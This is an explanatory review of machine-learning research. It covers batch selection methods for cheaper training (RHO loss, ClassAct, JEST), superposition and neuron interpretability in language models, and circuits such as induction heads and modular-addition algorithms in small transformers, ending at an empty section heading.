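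Mindermann and colleagues counted training steps because they assumed that additional machines would do the scoring in parallel, which can save time but not compute. They kept one example in ten, so each example they kept required ten forward passes for scoring plus the equivalent of three for training, about 4.3 times the usual compute. On Clothing-1M, the method still matched ordinary training with 2.7 times less compute, even including the reference model. On clean CIFAR-10, halving the number of epochs would not have saved enough compute to offset the scoring.

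The CIFAR-10 baseline also looks weak. It reached 87 per cent accuracy with 25,000 images, while the regularised networks in Munjal and colleagues' active learning retest reached 89.7 per cent with 20,000 images chosen at random. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different training recipes.

### A retest with fixed time budgets

In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) retested several methods for training language models faster, including two batch selection methods, selective backprop and RHO loss. They trained a 120-million-parameter version of BERT and another early transformer, T5, giving each method 6, 12 or 24 hours on the same reference hardware, and compared the finished models. They tested batch selection only on BERT, reasoning that the choice of model should matter little, and varied the training data instead, using three collections of text.

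Neither selection method improved on ordinary training. The table gives average scores on GLUE, a standard set of language tasks, after training on C4, a collection of web pages.

| Training budget | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.3 |
| Selective backprop | 75.3 | 76.6 | 77.9 |
| RHO loss | 75.7 | 76.5 | 77.8 |

The differences at 24 hours are within the variation between seeds, but loss on unseen text was also lower with ordinary training (2.10) than with selective backprop (2.18) or RHO loss (2.16). RHO loss had an advantage in this comparison, because Kaddour and colleagues did not count the time spent training its reference model.

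A second version of the 12-hour test excluded the time spent on selection, so every method made the same number of updates. With that time included, training would have taken about 1.7 times as long with selective backprop and 5.3 times as long with RHO loss. RHO loss now reached a slightly lower loss than ordinary training (2.19 compared with 2.21) but a lower GLUE score (77.2 compared with 77.8). Selective backprop was about level with ordinary training on both measures. The time spent scoring examples was therefore not the only problem, because the examples selected from this text were hardly better than random ones.

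Part of the earlier speed-ups came from comparing runs at different points in their learning-rate schedules. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually towards zero over a run. While it is high, the parameters keep overshooting, and the model reaches its best performance only when the rate has fallen all the way. Suppose two runs of 100,000 steps follow the same schedule, but one uses a method that skips some computation and finishes in 8 hours, while ordinary training takes 10. After 8 hours, the faster run's learning rate is near zero. The ordinary run is only at step 80,000 and its learning rate is still too high, so it performs worse than the fair baseline, which is an ordinary run whose learning rate reaches zero at hour 8.

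Kaddour and colleagues found this flaw in several of the original papers, including the one on selective backprop, but did not list the RHO loss paper among them. They also showed that a real gain can disappear with longer training. They tested layer stacking, which starts with a shallow network and copies its layers to make a deeper one. After 6 hours of training, T5 scored 38.9 on a set of instruction tasks with stacking and 34.2 with ordinary training. After 24 hours, it scored 38.9 with stacking and 39.5 with ordinary training.

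### Scoring with much smaller models

RHO loss uses a small reference model but still runs the large model on every candidate example. *Bad Students Make Great Teachers* (Evans, Pathak and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by adding a third network. Its method scores examples with two small models of the same size. The reference model is trained beforehand, and the "online" model trains alongside the large model on the same selected examples. Each example's score is the online model's loss minus the reference model's. The large model, called the learner, runs only on the selected examples. The method is called ClassAct for image classification and ActiveCLIP for models that match images with captions.

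Evans and colleagues reported that ClassAct needed up to 46 per cent fewer updates than random order on JFT, a dataset of 300 million images, and that ActiveCLIP needed up to 51 per cent fewer on ALIGN, a noisy collection of 1.8 billion captioned images. They reported total compute savings of up to 25 per cent. The largest reductions in updates did not save compute. The ActiveCLIP run with 51 per cent fewer updates used scoring models as large as the learner and took 2.6 times as much compute as ordinary training. With small scoring models, ActiveCLIP matched ordinary training on ImageNet with 43 per cent fewer updates and 26 per cent less compute.

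Selection saves compute when

(3*F*_learn + ρ*F*_act) β + 3*F*_ref < 3*F*_learn

The right-hand side is the compute for one ordinary update per example, where *F*_learn is the compute for one forward pass through the learner. On the left, ρ is the number of examples scored for each one used, and *F*_act is the compute for scoring one. β is the number of updates needed divided by the number needed with random order. The last term is the compute for training the reference model, where *F*_ref is the compute for one forward pass through that model.

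In one ClassAct experiment, the learner was a vision transformer with 304 million parameters, and the scoring models were 47 times cheaper to run. The method rejected half the examples, so ρ = 2, and needed 26 per cent fewer updates, so β = 0.74. Setting *F*_learn = 1 and *F*_ref = 1/47 gives these totals:

| Method | Cost of scoring one example | Total | Compared with random order |
|---|---|---|---|
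| Random order | – | 3.00 | – |
| Two small scorers | 2*F*_ref = 0.04 | (3 + 0.09) × 0.74 + 0.06 = 2.35 | 22% less |
| Original RHO scoring | *F*_ref + *F*_learn = 1.02 | (3 + 2.04) × 0.74 + 0.06 = 3.80 | 27% more |

With small scorers, selection saves compute if it reduces the number of updates by about 5 per cent, but with RHO's scoring it has to reduce them by 42 per cent. The formula slightly overstates RHO's compute, because a program can reuse the learner's forward pass for the examples it selects. That would lower the additional compute in this case from 27 to about 2 per cent, which is still not a saving.

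The calculation also assumes that RHO would reduce updates as much as ClassAct does. When Evans and colleagues compared the two directly, using a smaller learner and half of JFT, RHO with a small reference model did not reduce the number of updates and used 79 per cent more compute. ClassAct needed 18 per cent fewer updates and used 3 per cent less compute. The saving was small partly because the scorers did not use much less compute than this learner. A method that barely saves compute on a medium-sized model can therefore save clearly more on a larger one, provided that small models still pick good examples for it.

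In tests by Evans and colleagues, choosing examples by learnability scores from small models still reduced the number of updates needed to train a much larger learner. Shrinking the scorers from a quarter of the learner's compute to a 47th lowered the reduction in updates only from 31 to 26 per cent. Scorers up to 1,000 times smaller than the learner still gave a 16 per cent reduction. A simpler rule, which favours examples on which the reference model has low loss, worked with the larger scorers but did worse than random order with the small ones. The gain from learnability scores persisted across all the training budgets that they tried for the 304-million-parameter learner.

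### Choosing whole batches

Models that match images with captions learn by comparing each image with every caption in its batch. A photograph of a terrier is easy to match when the other captions are about bridges, and harder when they are about other terriers, so the value of an example depends on the rest of the batch. *Data curation via joint example selection further accelerates multimodal learning* (Evans, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2024) introduced JEST, which accounts for this by filling a batch in 16 rounds. The first round uses each pair's own learnability score, and each later round scores the remaining candidates against the pairs already in the batch. In the main experiments, JEST kept 32,768 of 163,840 pairs.

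The basic method uses the learner itself to score candidates, so each update takes 2.33 times as much compute. Flexi-JEST reduces this to 1.10 times by scoring images at low resolution and doing half its training at low resolution. The claim of up to 13 times fewer updates is for the full-resolution version, and the claim of 10 times less compute is for Flexi-JEST. In the table, "++" marks runs with an enlarged reference dataset, and SigLIP is the baseline trained in random order.

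| Method | Training pairs | Compute (% of SigLIP) | ImageNet accuracy | Right caption found first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 40 billion | 100 | 76.7 | 65.2 |
| JEST++ | 4 billion | 23 | 76.9 | 70.3 |
| Flexi-JEST++ | 4 billion | 11 | 75.8 | 68.0 |

The reported figures exclude the compute used to train the reference model on 5 billion pairs. Including it in a single Flexi-JEST++ run would raise the total from 11 to about 24 per cent of SigLIP's compute, reducing the saving from ninefold to fourfold. Developers who reuse the reference model for many runs would get closer to the ninefold saving.

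The gain also looks larger when measured by the number of examples needed to reach a given score than when measured by the score itself. With 4 billion pairs in random order, accuracy on ImageNet was 73.6 per cent, and ten times as many pairs raised it by only about 3 points. Any method that adds 3 points at 4 billion pairs therefore counts as a tenfold speed-up. The improvement on matching captions was larger, at about 9 points for the same number of pairs.

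Much of JEST's advantage comes from the reference model's training data. Average performance rose by 2.7 per cent when the reference model was trained on 100 million strictly filtered pairs, but by only 0.3 per cent when it was trained on a billion loosely filtered ones. JEST thus uses a small curated dataset to guide selection from a much larger one, and Evans and colleagues say its main limitation is that it needs the curated dataset. They also tested it on LAION-2B, which is public, so outside groups can check the result. With 1.3 billion training pairs, JEST++ reached 66.8 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 57.2 for random order and 65.5 for the best earlier filtering method, which had used four times as many pairs. Google DeepMind developed both ClassAct and JEST and ran all of these tests.

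### Why the two sets of results can both be right

The ClassAct experiments agree with the BERT retest by Kaddour and colleagues that the older methods help little, if at all. On JFT, favouring high-loss examples was only marginally better than random order, and RHO loss with a small reference model gave no gain. Kaddour and colleagues never tested using small models to score examples for a large one, so their results don't contradict ClassAct's saving in compute.

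The learning-rate flaw doesn't explain that saving either. Evans and colleagues measured how early a ClassAct run matched the best result of a completed ordinary run. At that point the ClassAct run's learning rate was still falling, so the comparison probably understated ClassAct's advantage.

Using less compute for scoring can't fully explain the difference, because selection failed on BERT even when the scoring compute wasn't counted. The data probably matters too. About 20 per cent of JFT's labels are wrong, so a selection method has many mislabelled examples to avoid. BERT learns by predicting hidden words, so it has no human labels that could be wrong, although web text has its own quality problems.

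The reference model's training data also differed. In the BERT test, it was held-out text with no sign of stricter filtering than the rest. ActiveCLIP did best when the reference model was trained on a cleaner dataset than the learner. On ALIGN, a reference model trained on the cleaner set reduced updates by 48 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for one trained on ALIGN itself. The clean data alone doesn't explain this, since a model trained on the clean set in random order scored about 47 per cent on ImageNet, while one trained on ALIGN with the clean reference model scored 53 per cent.

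The two studies differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most. A direct test would train a language model on noisy text for a fixed time, using small scorers and a reference model trained on cleaner text. The baseline would be ordinary training for the same amount of time, with the learning rate falling to zero by the end.

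## Superposition in toy models and in real networks, 2022–2026

Saliency maps and influence functions trace a network's output back to its input or training data, but they don't explain the activations in between. One way to explain those is to take each neuron, a unit that produces one activation, and describe what makes it fire. Researchers who tried this kept finding neurons that fit no single description. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) described a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

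Researchers call a neuron *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated kinds of input. For several years the leading explanation for these neurons was *superposition*. A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. A layer with 1,000 activations has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, the layer represents more features than that by letting their directions overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built a network small enough to show when this happens.

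### The toy model

The input *x* is a list of *n* numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. Every number is zero with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the rest. The network compresses the list into *m* numbers, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and then tries to rebuild it:

*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

Column *i* of the matrix *W*, written *Wᵢ*, is the direction that feature *i* gets in the hidden layer *h*. The list *b* holds one adjustable offset per feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the average over many inputs of

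Σ *Iᵢ* (*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*)²

where the importance weight *Iᵢ* reflects the fact that some features matter more than others for a network's task. Before the ReLU, the output for feature *i* is

‖*Wᵢ*‖² *xᵢ* + Σ (*Wᵢ* · *Wⱼ*) *xⱼ* + *bᵢ*, summing over every other feature *j*

The first term is the signal. The sum is *interference*, which disappears only if the directions are at right angles.

The smallest interesting case has two equally important features and one hidden dimension, so *W* is a pair of numbers. With *W* = (1, 0), the first feature takes up the whole dimension, and the network can do no better than always output the second feature's average. With *W* = (1, −1) and no offset, the two features share the dimension by pointing in opposite directions.

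| Input | Hidden value | Output with *W* = (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0) |
| (0, 0.6) | −0.6 | (0, 0.6) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.2 | (0.2, 0) |

Sharing works perfectly when only one feature is present, but badly when both are. It depends on the ReLU because the first input would otherwise produce (0.8, −0.8).

Let *p* = 1 − *S* be the probability that a feature is present. The expected loss is *p*²/3 if the two features share the dimension and *p*/3 − *p*²/4 if the first feature gets all of it. If both features are always present, the loss from sharing is four times as high (0.333 against 0.083). If each is present a tenth of the time, it is about a ninth as high (0.0033 against 0.0308). The two losses are equal at *p* = 4/7. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, sharing has the lower loss only when *p* is below 0.16. Training can also adjust the weights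 and offsets, which moves these thresholds somewhat, but the best arrangement still changes abruptly, which Elhage and colleagues call a phase change. Depending on a feature's importance and sparsity, the network ignores it, gives it a dimension of its own, or stores it in superposition.

With more features, the directions form regular shapes. When the data is dense, a network with five features and two dimensions represents only the two most important features. As the features become sparser, it stores four of them as two opposite pairs, and then all five as the corners of a pentagon. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a larger run with 400 features and 30 dimensions, in which the network divided its dimensions among many small shapes.

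| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.40 |

Tighter packing causes more interference. In a pentagon of unit-length directions, a feature at full strength adds 0.31 to each of its two neighbours and −0.81 to each of the two features opposite. The ReLU removes the negative values. An offset of −0.31 removes the positive ones but also lowers the output for the feature that is present. Longer direction vectors can only partly correct this reduction.

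### More directions than dimensions

If real networks work like the toy model, they should have more features than dimensions, nearly perpendicular feature directions, some polysemantic neurons, and features arranged in regular geometric shapes. *Toy Models of Superposition* presents superposition and the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons as things that will probably generalise, but expresses much less confidence about the geometry.

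In a transformer, the toy model's hidden layer corresponds most closely to the *residual stream*, a shared list of activations that every layer reads from and adds to. The clearest sign that this stream represents more features than it has dimensions is the number of tokens. A language model first looks up an embedding, which is a list of numbers, for each token. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) gives typical vocabularies of 30,000 to 130,000 tokens and widths of 768 to 8,192 dimensions, so the embeddings alone outnumber the dimensions many times over. Sparse autoencoders, which are based on the idea of superposition, have also extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, far more than it has dimensions. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because researchers set the maximum number of features in advance.

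Guha also measured the cosine similarity (0 for perpendicular, 1 for the same direction) between token embeddings in dozens of open models. The models fell into two groups. In the first, the mean similarity plus two standard deviations was below 0.1, as near-perpendicular packing requires. In the second, that sum exceeded 0.2, and the average pair of embeddings was clearly not perpendicular. Nearly all the models in the second group use the same embedding table for input tokens and for predicting output tokens.

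The low similarities between embeddings are consistent with superposition but don't show that training produced it. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions are already almost perpendicular, with a typical similarity of about 0.016, and Guha found that training largely preserves this starting arrangement.

A stronger test is whether superposition predicts something measurable in large models. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used the toy model to derive how loss should fall with width. Random directions in *m* dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/*m*, so doubling the width halves the interference. When superposition was strong, the toy model's loss fell roughly in proportion to 1/*m* for many distributions of feature frequency. When superposition was weak, the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. Open language models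 showed strong superposition and a loss that fell roughly as 1/*m*. This is the best quantitative match between the toy model and real ones, although wider models usually have more layers, so width may not be the only cause.

### Circles, clusters and correlated features

The toy model's regular shapes have transferred worst. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that language models arrange days of the week and months of the year in circles. Each day is a point in a plane, between the days before and after it, rather than a separate direction spread away from the others. Studies using sparse autoencoders also found that related features cluster together, whereas the toy model's features spread apart.

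In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) traced the difference to the toy data. Features in the standard toy model occur independently, unlike words in real text. Suppose instead that the two features always occur together at equal strength. The opposite arrangement, *W* = (1, −1), then gives a hidden value of zero and loses both. Pointing both features the same way, with *W* = (0.71, 0.71), makes each output half of *x*₁ plus half of *x*₂, which is exactly right because the two are equal. The interference now helps, and the network doesn't need the ReLU.

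To test this on realistic data, Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of network on Wikipedia text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. With 1,000 hidden dimensions, the months formed a circle. "Christmas" lined up with "December", so the presence of one helped the network reconstruct the other. With only 200 dimensions, words clustered by meaning. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, restored them.

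Weight decay matters because keeping features apart requires larger weights. Filtering out interference takes a total squared weight of about one per feature, or 10,000 here, while exploiting correlations takes about one per dimension, or 200 in the narrowest network. Developers normally train language models with weight decay, so it is a plausible reason for the clusters in those models. However, this explanation comes from a toy model that only had to reproduce a list of words.

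Opposite pairs still appeared in a smaller test with 12 features correlated in a ring. The network formed a circle when it had fewer than 6 dimensions and opposite pairs when it had between 6 and 10. Elhage and colleagues were therefore right about the geometry for the data they used, and right to doubt that it would generalise.

According to a note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, most interpretability methods could adapt easily to features with several dimensions, such as circles, provided that the representation stays mathematically linear. Linearity here means that a stronger feature is represented by a longer vector, and two features together by the sum of their vectors. The toy model cannot test whether representations are linear, because the experimenter builds linearity into it.

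Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found cases where both rules fail in language models. The experiments used steering vectors, which are lists of numbers added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. One vector steered a model towards four different tasks depending only on the vector's length. Two other vectors each steered towards one task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third. Hewitt optimised the vectors to behave this way, so the results show that a network can respond very non-linearly to some directions, but not that its learned features behave like this. Hewitt replies that the usual ways of finding steering vectors are no more natural, and accepts that some directions may still be linear.

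### The neurons themselves

The most serious challenge to superposition concerns the polysemantic neurons it was meant to explain. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* had already distinguished the two. If a layer has two neurons and represents two features along the diagonals between them, each neuron responds to both features, even though the features are at right angles and the layer has enough dimensions for both. A polysemantic neuron therefore does not prove that a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

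*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that superposition was the wrong explanation even for InceptionV1. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find one of the original examples, in which a car feature seemed to spread across a set of dog neurons. The superposition account required a later neuron to put the pieces of the car back together, but re-examination found none that did. The neuron for cats and cars turned out to respond to a V shape that both contain, according to Newsroom America's report on the essay (2026), which summarises an *MIT Technology Review* interview.

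Cammarata then retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements in architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. The original network had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, but in the new version 99 to 100 per cent were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were all broadly interpretable. In the smaller ones, a neuron covered a coarser concept, such as cars in general, while the larger ones had neurons for particular kinds of car. The toy model instead predicts that a network with too little capacity will combine unrelated features, because its features are independent and have no broader category in common.

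Cammarata examined Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters. A neuron in a modern transformer can have a positive or a negative activation, each with a different meaning, so Cammarata counted the two signs, or *poles*, separately. Roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main function, about 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7 per cent of neurons as interpretable.

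The two figures come from different models, tools and standards. The new one is a preliminary estimate that depends on how weak an activation must be before the researcher ignores it and on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Cammarata counts this as one concept that gained a related branch, but a stricter judge might count two. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture, and Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch.

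Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed with a more systematic study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. The study covered neurons in the model's MLP layers, which alternate with attention. It had three parts:

- The researchers switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the chosen experts for each token. The model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent.
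- They traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, then grouped its firings by these connections. Most neurons had a single role or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect.
- AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a judge model used it to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text. In a harder test, simulated activations repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

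The 95 per cent figure is easy to reach, because a random passage is seldom related to the neuron's subject. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

### What a neuron adds

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) looked at each neuron's output as well as the inputs that make it fire. An MLP neuron multiplies its activation by one fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap translated these vectors into concepts with a tool called the J-lens, and checked the interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

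One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fired for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, but in both cases it added the token "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Individual facts depended on many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

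This is strong evidence against the prediction that a lack of room commonly produces arbitrary mixtures in neurons. If a neuron used one fixed vector for two unrelated features, it would tend to add both whenever it fired, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted one. The result depends on how well the J-lens reads a vector. It does not count against the first two predictions, which concern the residual stream and not the neurons.

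*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) makes the same distinction. The residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, because all the layers share it. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 459,000 neurons read from and write to a stream of 4,096 numbers. Linsefors argues that superposition in the neurons too would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile.

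When many features share the residual stream, a network can be hard to understand even if its features are clear. If one component writes in a direction that slightly overlaps with the one another reads from, the two appear connected whether or not the connection does anything useful. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studied these accidental connections in a one-layer transformer. Anthropic had earlier seen a possible sign of them in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model, where many apparent connections linked features that were never active together in millions of tokens.

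Readable neurons already have some practical value. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons from open models to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did.

### More neurons in larger models

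The Goodfire sparsity figures come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It counted how many neurons each model had to keep per token to stop loss rising by more than 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the largest had 36 times as many neurons, so the number kept still rose about twentyfold.

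| Model family | Sizes compared | Neurons kept per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

These counts show that a larger model can use a smaller fraction of its neurons and still be harder to explain in full, but they don't test whether each neuron has one meaning. Using a mixture-of-experts model may also have made the original result look stronger than it was. In two such models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the model sorts tokens before they reach an expert, though inneratom-ai had not yet checked this in the model Goodfire used.

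Explaining a single behaviour takes far fewer neurons than preserving all of a model's predictions. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons gave as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders did, and they traced circuits of only about 100 neurons.

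## Circuits found in small transformers and looked for in large ones, 2021–2026

A *circuit* is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as copying a word or adding two numbers. Researchers study circuits to learn how a network combines neurons to produce an answer, which they can't learn just from knowing what each neuron responds to. They worked out the first detailed transformer circuits in models with one or two layers, where they could check each step against the parameters. They have since looked for two of these circuits, one for copying and one for addition, in models with billions of parameters.

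### Induction heads

For each token, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, then copies information from the values of the best matches. An *induction head* uses this to continue a repeated sequence. Suppose a text contains the tokens A B and later A again:

1. In an earlier layer, another head copies information about each token into the next one, so the activations at B now record that A came before it.
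2. At the second A, the induction head's query matches keys that record a preceding A. The head therefore attends to B.
3. The head copies B, which makes the model more likely to predict B next.

The rule works for any A and B, so researchers detect these heads by giving a model the same random sequence of tokens twice. An ordinary transformer needs at least two layers to apply the rule, because step 2 uses the result of step 1. The heads in Trott's study, which look back exactly one token, can carry out step 1.

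Researchers at Anthropic identified induction heads in 2021 in a two-layer transformer with attention but no MLP layers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that such heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. The paper defined in-context learning as predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, and measured it as the fall in loss between the 50th token and the 500th.

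"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) studied 34 transformers and measured in-context learning by how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this measure rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 early in training, and induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models showed neither change, but when the researchers altered the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads, one-layer models showed the same rise. Switching off induction heads in small attention-only models removed almost all of their in-context learning.

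Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence separately for small models, which had one to six layers, and large models, which had up to 13 billion parameters.

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

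The researchers had no results from switching off heads in the large models, which was the most important test. They also had only about 15 snapshots of each large model's training, so two changes could seem to happen at the same time when they didn't. Other mechanisms that need two layers might have formed in the same period. Still, some induction heads in the 13-billion-parameter model did more than copy. One matched words across English, French and German, and another picked out earlier examples that followed the same pattern as the current line.

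### A different kind of head in larger models

In-context learning more often means learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, such as pairs of words with opposite meanings. A competing explanation attributes this ability to *function-vector heads*, whose outputs encode the task. To find them, researchers shuffle the answers in a prompt's examples so that the task is no longer clear. They then replace one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

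Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They replaced the outputs of selected heads with averages, which removes prompt-specific information from those outputs, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt.

In Yin and Steinhardt's first tests, removing induction heads did more harm than removing random heads, as earlier studies had found. But heads that score highly as induction heads also tend to score fairly highly as function-vector heads, and vice versa. When they spared the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters did about as much harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially.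 The gap between the effects of removing each kind of head grew with model size, from little difference in the 70-million-parameter model.

The result reversed on the measure that Olsson and colleagues used. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads, although the difference shrank as models grew. The 2022 claim therefore partly holds under its original definition but does not extend to learning a task from examples. Yin and Steinhardt consider the choice of measure the main reason for the disagreement, more important than model size.

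The training record suggests a link between the two mechanisms. In the seven models whose training Yin and Steinhardt followed, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simpler induction mechanism helps a model learn the function-vector mechanism, but they did not test this by preventing induction heads from forming. Larger models also have induction heads, but the claim that these heads are important has not held up there, at least for the ability that most people mean by in-context learning.

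### How a small transformer adds

Addition modulo 113 works like addition on a clock with 113 hours, so 70 + 60 gives 17. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of all possible sums. It soon memorised these but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it reached nearly perfect accuracy on the unseen sums too, a late jump called *grokking*.

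The network had learnt to turn numbers into angles. For a frequency *k*, it represents the number *a* by the sine and cosine of *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. It combines two numbers with the school identity

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

and the matching identity for sines. Each possible answer *c* then gets a score that is a weighted sum, over several frequencies, of

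cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

This cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.

At frequency 14, the number 70 becomes 14 × 70 = 980 steps of 1/113 of a turn, which leaves 76 steps after eight full turns. Similarly, 60 becomes 49 steps. Together they make 125 steps, or 12 after another full turn. The correct answer, 70 + 60 = 17 modulo 113, is also at 12 steps. But 25 is at 11 steps, so this frequency hardly distinguishes 17 from 25. The network used five frequencies, which the table weights equally for simplicity.

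| Frequency | Score for 17 | Score for 18 | Score for 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

The evidence for this explanation is unusually complete. The formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's output scores, and replacing those scores with the formula's values lowered the loss on unseen sums. Removing the five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, and removing all the others slightly improved performance.

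### The same task with another algorithm

Even so, a small change to the network can produce a different circuit. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. A transformer with standard attention learnt the algorithm above, which they call the Clock. When attention was fixed regardless of the input, the transformer learnt a different algorithm, the Pizza.

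Both place numbers on circles. The Clock adds two angles, which requires multiplying sines and cosines, and attention can do that. The Pizza averages the two points and uses the direction of the midpoint, which requires only absolute values. Its score for an answer has an additional factor:

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The factor shrinks towards zero when the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. On an ordinary clock, the centre is the midpoint of both 1 and 7 and 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. The network compensates by using several circles. With one circle left, the fixed-attention network got 32.8 per cent of sums right, and with three it got 91.4 per cent. On individual circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the network's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75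 per cent.

Zhong and colleagues found sharp switches between the Clock and Pizza algorithms as they varied network width and attention strength. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza at once, and others used more complicated methods. Finding circles in a network's activations therefore doesn't show that it uses the Clock. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a more general description that would cover the different solutions. Such a description may be more useful for studying larger models, since the details vary even among small ones.

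Part of the apparent variety can come from how researchers analyze the networks. Earlier work suggested that networks multiply modulo a prime with a less interpretable algorithm that uses all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that a transformer instead turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so adding the exponents gives their product, 3⁶, which is 1. The circuit looks simple once the researcher orders the numbers by their exponents.

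### Addition in pretrained language models

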